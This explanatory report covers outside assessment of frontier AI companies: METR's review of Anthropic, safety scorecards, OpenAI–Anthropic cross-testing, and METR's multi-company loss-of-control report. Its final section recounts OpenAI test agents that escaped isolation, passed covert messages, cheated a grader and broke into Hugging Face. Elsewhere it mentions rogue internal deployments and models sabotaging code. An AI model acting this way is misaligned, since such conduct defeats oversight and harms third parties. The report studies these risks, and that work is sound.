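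METR reasonably treated the polls as very loose evidence, since it had doubted a more formal survey of the same company's staff in February. In an earlier dispute about such figures, the AI safety group Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what a reported fourfold gain meant. One natural meaning is that AI helps as much as if every technical employee could fit four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, into each hour. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely.

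But a large gain in researchers' speed might only double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra estimated that after several months of faster progress, when the easier ideas had been used up, researchers might need to work about ten times as fast to keep the overall pace doubled. This estimate closely matches the polls, but both numbers are very uncertain, so the match is only weak evidence for either.

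METR's guess of 80% also shows that the threshold is ambiguous. Suppose the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would still have risen to 1.2, so Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as in the past but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). According to Zinner, the policy compares the current pace both with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much and with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If both comparisons have to show a doubling, the company in this example has not crossed the threshold. Cotra reads the rule as requiring a doubling over the past rate that is plausibly due to automation, and concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

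### What Anthropic redacted

METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, details of what might slow its research, forecasts for future models, and much of the reasoning behind METR's view that AI was now the main cause of the acceleration. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered without revealing the redacted material.

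Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, interpreted METR's assessment as finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If Lorica's reading is right, this may be METR's most alarming finding, because a bottleneck such as scarce computing power for experiments is the main reason to expect the acceleration to level off. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers cannot examine it.

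Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on social media. According to Brinsa, who cites the Associated Press, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up.

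This is a better defence of secrecy than companies usually have. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing ways to achieve it would increase the danger that METR was investigating. The argument is strongest for technical details, such as which changes to training worked best, and weaker for a measurement of the pace of research. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing text was of each kind. Secrecy here serves Anthropic's business as well as safety, and McCandlish holds one of the two posts responsible for judging Anthropic's risk under its own policy, so he was defending limits on the evidence that others could use to question that judgement.

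METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". That judgement is more independent than Anthropic's own, because METR controlled its methods and conclusions and Anthropic no longer had the general veto it had held over the February review. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

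METR also disclosed two pressures on its own staff. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. It criticised them anyway, but needing companies to invite it back gives it some reason to soften its criticism.

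Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting any assessment. He also suggested that Congress should obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. That would let someone other than the company and its invited assessor examine the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

### Crossing the threshold on a forecast

Zinner compared successive versions of Anthropic's share-sale filing and found that the company's public position changed quickly that autumn. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its general pace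 and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models.

The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it was uncertain but did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the other statement concerns the company's expected progress. But someone who read only the system card would have got the opposite impression, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

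Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations. Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time scores show an acceleration, the research behind it is already months old. A company that waited for conclusive scores would take precautions too late. But a forecast is harder to check than past results. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR had seen some forecasts for future models but could not publish them, so outsiders could not judge whether Anthropic had decided too early or too late.

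## Public scorecards of company safety practice

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but most outsiders have only what companies publish and what they disclose when asked. Several groups grade companies on this material so that readers can compare them without studying hundreds of pages of system cards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practice as a whole, while two academic scorecards cover safety frameworks and openness.

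### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, especially AI. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

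The staff also sent each company 35 questions about practices that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protections and the access given to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered for the two previous editions.

Seven specialists in AI research and governance then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. Anthropic scored highest (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47)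 and Mistral (0.33).

Small differences between these numbers mean little. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the institute's scorecard and as a C+ in its text, because the boundary between the two is 2.3. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a 2.0 came from reviewers who nearly agreed or from an average of several Bs and Ds.

The overall grade is also a poor guide to how well a company tests its models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment, the domain that covers testing, and the institute placed OpenAI slightly ahead. Anthropic leads overall because of its grades in other domains. In governance, for example, it received a B, while OpenAI received a C and Google DeepMind a C-.

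### What the risk-assessment grade measures

The risk-assessment domain has six indicators. Some concern what a company does, and others concern how well it explains what it does.

| Indicator | What counts in a company's favour | Testing or disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Systematic tests before release, in areas such as biology, cyber and AI research | Testing, as system cards describe it |
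| Elicitation | A clear explanation of how the company brought out the model's full abilities | Disclosure |
| Human uplift trials | Controlled experiments with people, with published methods and findings | Both |
| Independent review of evaluations | Outside experts who check the company's tests and conclusions, and publish what they find | Both |
| External testing before release | Outsiders with deep access, independence and freedom to publish | Testing, from system cards and survey answers |
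| Bug bounties | Rewards for outsiders who find ways around a model's safeguards | Mostly a practice that outsiders can see for themselves |

Even the indicators about testing depend on disclosure, because nearly all the evidence comes from the companies. When a system card leaves out a test, the evidence sheet reads "Not Mentioned", and reviewers cannot tell whether the company skipped the test or ran it without reporting it. The grading scale does not distinguish between these cases. An F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled", which is a judgement about safety, but when reviewers assessed DeepSeek's dangerous capability evaluations, their only evidence was that the company had disclosed nothing about them.

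The grades also depend on the choice of model, because the institute assessed each company's testing on a single flagship. For Anthropic this was Opus 4.7. Anthropic had run uplift trials on the previous version, Opus 4.6, but not on Opus 4.7, and the institute concluded that no company had run an uplift trial on its flagship. The evidence sheet also shows no independent review of evaluations at any of the nine companies, although METR had finished its critical review of part of Anthropic's February risk report five weeks before the cut-off. That review concerned Opus 4.6, which may be why the institute did not count it.

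Candour can even put a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after a period of broad internal use. In response, the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before such use begins. The evidence sheet lists no such timing for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and neither received that recommendation.

### Grading written promises

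Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, scored the twelve published safety frameworks without using test results. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into four equally weighted parts: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who is responsible. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

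One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored the fourth. Two colleagues then checked all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The standard is deliberately demanding, so it is more useful to compare these scores with what companies already do. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is largest in governance, where the best existing practices combined would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept.

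A score based on a company's promises can be out of date or too generous. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from before the company withdrew its promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues score the promises in a framework, so a company can break one without losing points. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its evaluation results.

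### Grading openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) records whether 13 companies disclose each of 100 facts about their flagship models, from the sources of training data to the water used in training. The index, which began at Stanford University, does not try to grade safety. Two team members scored each fact independently and agreed 89% of the time.

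Five of the 100 indicators concern risk. A company gets a point for each of the following:

- listing the risks it considered
- testing for risks before release and publishing the results at release
- publishing the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests
- naming the outsiders who evaluated the model before release
- naming the parties it contracted to evaluate risks

Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had tested for risks before release and reported the results on time. IBM alone received all five points, and its overall score of 95 is the highest in the index's history.

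IBM's result shows why openness and safety need separate grades. The company said its model cost about $10 million to build, which is modest for the industry. A model of that scale is unlikely to help a weapon-maker much, so IBM can publish its tests with little danger. A frontier developer that keeps its biology questions secret loses the point for repeatable tests, even though secrecy may be the safer choice.

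### Whether the scorecards agree

Five companies appear in all three scorecards.

| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, risk assessment | Framework rating | Transparency Index, risk indicators met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 34% | 3 of 5 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% | 3 of 5 |
| Google | 2.01 | C+ | 20% | 1 of 5 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 21% | 1 of 5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | 16% | 0 of 5 |

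Anthropic is first or joint first in every column and xAI is last. The scorecards differ most on Google. The AI Safety Index places it well above Meta, while Stelling and colleagues place it one percentage point below. They explain that Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios and contains more detailed commitments to monitor models after release, whereas Google's uses more phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index also counts tests and safety research, where Google has a stronger record than Meta.

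Google's single point in the Transparency Index and its C+ for risk assessment concern different models about a year apart, which may explain why the two grades seem hard to reconcile. Wan and colleagues examined Gemini 2.5 and found that Google did not name the outsiders it had hired to evaluate risks. The Future of Life Institute examined Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its evidence sheet lists Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

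The three groups' broad agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be. All three rely mainly on the companies' own accounts, so one inaccurate document could mislead them all. SaferAI also supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the AI Safety Index's section on frameworks, though the institute's reviewers did their own scoring.

Scores can also rise without any change in a model. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their first scores, the companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 19 disclosures each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those that let the researchers prepare them.

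### What a grade can establish

A company that publishes more about its testing could easily get a better grade than one that has done more to make its model safe. For example, one company might spend months on a trial with novices, find and fix a serious weakness, and publish only a paragraph about it, while another runs a few saturated question sets and describes them in thirty careful pages.

The graders acknowledge that their scores depend on what companies disclose. Stelling and colleagues write that a company with strong internal practices might score below one with weaker practices but clearer documents. The Future of Life Institute finds it difficult to tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little, and it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also leaves out some important matters that companies rarely disclose, such as how much they spend on protecting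 their models from theft.

Disclosures about protecting models from theft offer some evidence that companies do not always publish the safety measures they take. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would secure their models, but an earlier study found that 11 of them had published nothing about doing so by the end of 2024. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies they assessed described their security measures, partly because the index had prompted new disclosures. The two groups only partly overlap, but some of these companies had probably taken such measures before they described them.

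A company can also get a good grade despite a serious failure. In July 2026 the institute listed Anthropic's classifiers among the industry's constructive attempts at safety, and a month later Anthropic reportedly disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers' coverage. The institute also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in the month of the Hugging Face break-in. The reviewers could not have known about the break-in, since their evidence ended on 3 June. But neither failure was visible in the documents they graded.

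A low grade therefore means that a company has not shown outsiders that it tests well, though it may still do so. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly notes that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs and are more useful for comparing how companies govern themselves.

Scorecards are much more reliable about what company documents say. An outsider can check whether a framework names someone with the power to stop a release, whether a company reported any test of AI research ability, and whether a promise has weakened since last year. These comparisons require no access to a model, and they can show a company that a rival already does what the company considers impractical.

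Graders also have a good reason to grade disclosure even when their real concern is safety. If they gave credit for unpublished tests, they would have to take each company's word that it had run them. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should document their safety practices publicly because outsiders need the documents to hold them to account.

### Objections to the graders

Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers have publicly criticised the companies they grade. On the institute's website, David Krueger of the University of Montreal calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, says they plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads Encode, whose general counsel publicly criticised the releases of GPT-5.3-Codex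 and Gemini 3 Deep Think.

Two indicators also reward agreement or cooperation more than safe practice. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The other records whether the company answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators in the information-sharing domain equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall grade, so their influence is probably small.

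To address concerns about bias, the Future of Life Institute chooses reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, averages their grades and publishes the evidence they saw. A reviewer's strong opinion is also different from a financial stake in a release. A reviewer who is equally harsh with every company lowers all the grades without changing their order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the finding that no company deserves better than a C+. But readers cannot check whether any reviewer was harsher on one company than on another, because the individual grades are secret.

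The academic graders disclose ties of their own. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its safety framework, which then came third in SaferAI's rating with 24%. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that they had finalised the scores by then, and that a colleague, Rishi Bommasani, independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Bommasani had helped write the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and their paper compares companies that signed the code with those that did not.

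Publishing the reasons for each score is a better safeguard than disclosure alone. If a company suspects Stelling and colleagues of favouring G42, it can check the passages they quoted from both frameworks and dispute individual scores. A company that receives a C from the institute's panel can challenge the evidence but cannot find out which reviewers marked it down.

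## Running the same tests on several companies' models

Giving several companies' models the same tests is a more direct comparison than a scorecard, which compares what companies write about their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 with each other's public models, and METR examined the internal models of four companies in 2026. Neither exercise ranked the models by safety.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

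In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI (2025) explained that the aim was to study propensities, the kinds of harmful behaviour a model might attempt. The exercise did not measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so its results do not show whether OpenAI's High threshold is stricter than Anthropic's CB-1.

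Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. The models kept the refusals they had learned in training. OpenAI used the public API to test the Claude models, and compared them with four of its own models on four kinds of behaviour.

| What OpenAI tested | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the operator over the user | Users try to extract a secret password | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
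| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 variations | The models that reason before answering mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
| Avoiding invented facts | Factual questions, without web access | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 gave more correct answers and more wrong ones |
| Avoiding scheming, such as breaking a promise and lying about it | 13 scenarios, each run 100 times | Almost no difference between the companies; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

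Although every model faced the same questions, these results are hard to compare because OpenAI's testers had found many of the hostile prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, then reused them on Claude. Suppose two equally robust models each give in to 100 of 1,000 hostile prompts, and their weaknesses are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the 100 prompts that defeated the first model, that model resists none of them and the second resists about 90. OpenAI acknowledged that reusing prompts this way probably helped Claude in a test where users pressed the model to break its instructions.

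The automated grader caused an error in the other direction. On the jailbreak test, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at first seemed slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI checked the answers by hand and concluded that grading mistakes caused most of the gap. The grader tended to miss refusals that politely redirected the user, and the Claude models gave more of these. OpenAI published this correction although it favoured a competitor.

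The result of a test for invented facts depends on how the tester values a refusal. If one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right, both are right half the time when they answer. The second gives more than three times as many right and wrong answers as the first, so a company can honestly present either model as the better one.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with human misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found o3 the most robust. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.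 None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because each company had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own far better. It had also made few adjustments to its tests for Claude. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes a broader warning from Anthropic's researchers that the science of such evaluations is "new and far from mature".

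The exercise was more useful for finding gaps in the companies' own testing than for ranking models. OpenAI reported that some of Anthropic's tests, such as those on whistleblowing, covered situations that OpenAI did not prioritise. A rival also has less reason than the developer to test a model leniently, although each company knew that the other would soon publish results on its models too.

OpenAI responded to several of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched a few weeks before the results were published and which Anthropic had not tested in the exercise. A second round could have checked those improvements, but neither company appears to have published one by early December 2026.

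### Comparing models without permission

Researchers do not need a rival's agreement to test its publicly available models. Participants in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, working with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, generated over 300,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between competing principles. Anthropic reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by researchers including staff of Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, follows up earlier work on models from across the industry and describes experiments in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

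METR has also tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) without the companies' involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. So outsiders can compare how different companies' public models behave, and when a company lets people download a model, they can also retrain it to remove its refusals.

Outsiders need a company's permission to test a closed model with its safeguards off, read its unedited reasoning, or test a model the company has not released. This access matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, because refusals can hide what a public model can do, and a company may use a more capable model internally than the one it sells.

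### METR's assessment of four companies

METR obtained this kind of access from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. It concerns the danger that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, might act against the wishes of the company they work inside.

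Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report and released it in May.

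METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought they could not yet make one that would survive a determined effort by the company to shut it down, but expected this to become more plausible within months. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which gives METR's warning some support but does not show whether the danger was greater at OpenAI than at the other three companies.

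Readers also cannot tell from METR's conclusion whether all four companies were about equally exposed or whether one accounted for most of the concern, because it describes internal agents at the four companies in general. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the companies' monitoring systems as of "variable quality", so METR was probably in a better position than any other outsider to compare the companies. However, it wrote that it had made efforts "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety".

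### The terms of access

The companies could not veto the public report. METR sent them a draft as a notice a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. But the companies had other ways to limit what readers learned.

Each company could withdraw without any announcement until it had approved the release of some non-public information. The report names four participants, but readers cannot know whether a fifth started and withdrew. METR lists Amazon, along with these four, among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. That may refer to separate work, but under these terms outsiders cannot check. If companies with worrying results are more likely to withdraw, a report on those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

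Companies that stayed could redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement, and that companies had removed a number of interesting details without the report showing where. METR rarely challenged redactions, partly to protect its working relationships. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out claims that can't be defended is good practice, but an assessor who wants to keep a company's goodwill may try less hard to defend them.

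METR disclosed all this itself, and wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". A reader commented under METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems broadly right, because an assessor cannot buy access to a company's unreleased model if the company does not want to give it. METR does not depend on AI companies for funding. It takes no money from them, though it gets free use of their models, and it does not accept donations from employees of frontier developers. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

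### Why METR avoided comparing the companies

If METR had promised to publish a ranking, the company that expected to come last would have had a strong reason to refuse. Once it had refused, the next-weakest company would have expected to come last, and so on. Publishing the names of companies that refused might have kept some of them in, since readers could have taken a refusal as a bad sign. METR instead let companies leave silently and tried not to compare those that stayed, which made taking part much less risky for companies.

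A ranking also mattered less for METR's purpose, which its *Progress Report* (2025) described as assessing the near-term risk of losing control of frontier AI across the whole industry. One company's agents could escape and cause a disaster even if three other companies had better monitoring. But the public also needs to know which company to worry about, and a company has less reason to improve if it learns in private that it is behind than if its customers and regulators also know.

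In return, METR got more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its earlier work with companies. The 2026 progress report says this let METR put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR could also assess each company as a whole, including models the company might never release, and repeat the assessment at regular intervals without waiting for a new product.

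The terms seem generous compared with some that METR accepted later the same year. METR (2026) had ten working days of API access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its Risk Report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

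### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison needs the same version of each test and the same grader. OpenAI's jailbreak results show why the grader matters. Its replayed prompts show that even identical questions can favour one company if the tester developed them on another company's models. A neutral assessor could write new questions or collect, for each company, an equal number of prompts that defeated its models.

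Each model should also get the same elicitation budget, including time, computing power, attempts and tools, but not always the same settings. OpenAI's models accept a message from the software developer that is separate from the system's instructions. In a test where users tried to make a maths tutor give away answers, adding this message raised o3's score above 98% and GPT-4.1's above 75%. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the message out of its main comparison. Testers who want to compare models would do the same, while those comparing the products people can build would let each model use its best setup.

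The models should also be at the same stage of development. If one company submits its public model and another submits an internal model that is six months newer, the second company may look more dangerous only because it gave the assessor better access. The testers have to treat safeguards consistently, either by removing them from every model or by testing every model with its company's own protections. If only "some" safeguards are removed, it is unclear whether both companies removed equivalent ones.

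Finally, the companies need the same rules on disclosure, or the more open company will look worse. Giving each company the same right to redact does not solve this, because one may use it and the other may not.

| Condition | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | METR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same test version | Partly: all models faced the same questions, but OpenAI had developed many of its own on OpenAI models | Probably, for the tests METR ran itself |
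| Same elicitation budget | No: each company knew its own models better | Unclear: one assessor removes the home advantage, but METR's summary gives no common budget |
| Same model stage | Partly: all were public, but some were older than others | Yes: each company's most capable internal model at the time |
| Same safeguards | Partly: both companies relaxed some | No: METR examined each company's own monitoring, which was part of its question |
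| Same disclosure rules | Unclear: each company published its own results | Only formally: all could redact, but each chose what to remove |

METR came closer to meeting the conditions for a fair comparison that require access, although OpenAI and Anthropic were nearer to publishing such a comparison. Most of the conditions concern how the testers work, so a company could meet them without revealing its training methods or dangerous biological information. Testing the models at the same stage of development is the hardest condition to arrange, because every company would have to hand over an unreleased model at about the same time.

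An assessor that works with competing companies must keep each company's secrets from the others. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions make it easier for rivals to take part, but they probably make it harder for METR's staff to compare one company's results with another's.

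### Plans for a second assessment

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. By 5 December it had not announced a second assessment covering several companies, and the recent assessments on its home page each covered one company. A second one could still be under way, since METR treats its relationships with developers as confidential.

In the meantime, METR has gained deeper access to individual companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has its own agreements with outside assessors. METR also gained the right to tell readers whenever Anthropic redacted material, as it did in its assessment of research acceleration. In the four-company report, METR had mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant.

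Single-company assessments could become comparable if assessors asked every developer the same questions. METR has proposed asking whether training hides evidence of misbehaviour, whether agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up research. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Assessors given identical access to two companies could therefore still get results that no one knows how to compare.

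## What tests can miss, whoever runs them

Even an independent body with full access to the models and no stake in the results would have to rely on the dangerous capability evaluations that exist today. In July 2026 a routine test at OpenAI led to a real cyberattack, and some of what went wrong had little to do with who ran the test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a published set of 898 hacking tasks, to measure how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on one task. It turned off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability, and it kept the agents on isolated computers. Some agents still got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the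 road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model built only for OpenAI's internal use, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The behaviour began two months before the attack, while OpenAI was still training new research models. OpenAI's technical report gives the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents that should have been isolated start leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this late in the month |
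| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym test, but advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service. OpenAI repairs it and resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages and regain access to the internet |
| 10–13 July | Agents prepare and carry out the attack on Hugging Face |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to discover what happened. It informs Hugging Face and then the public |

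Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate, and they spent six days on site. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI chose the questions and could redact the answers. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response, so for much of the timeline the public has only OpenAI's account.

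The two accounts differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated grader worked. Agents had already obtained correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got them, and they attacked another company to get past that check.

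Many agents were also working on tasks that may have had no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

### Which tests could have caught it

ExploitGym could not have caught the problem, because it measures skill at hacking and not whether a model stays within its instructions. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that several cyber tests had already shown models to be capable of such an attack. In one, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 consistently took over a simulated corporate network, a job that would take human experts several working days. The institute had also described a model that tried to get into the testing system itself after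 someone accidentally gave it an impossible task. That test was meant to measure ability, so it produced a warning about behaviour only by accident.

OpenAI has since built a test that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. Such a test might have revealed the danger in June if OpenAI had run it on a model it never planned to sell.

OpenAI also had monitors, AI programs that read a model's reasoning and actions and alert staff to suspicious behaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the claim is about the monitors in use in late August, when OpenAI knew what to look for. Staff also have to act on an alert, and they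 did not act on the one on 27 June.

An outside body with the power to stop the test might have been more cautious that day. It might also have seen the attack as an ordinary security problem, as OpenAI itself first did, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. An outside laboratory that ran ExploitGym with the safeguards off would have had to contain the same agents. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) concludes more broadly that some of the most dangerous behaviour can emerge during safety testing.

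OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind it has found from its models, but other companies have had smaller incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents escaping from isolated environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. METR wants companies to log every incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. These logs and investigations would add evidence that planned tests cannot supply, because they can cover misbehaviour that nobody anticipated.

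### Testing only the finished model

Outside assessors have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing AI for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing "could not have caught" the attack on Hugging Face. This is hard to dispute, because OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved, so pre-release tests would not have included it. Even a test of a finished product might have given false reassurance, because OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make such attacks more than a hundred times rarer.

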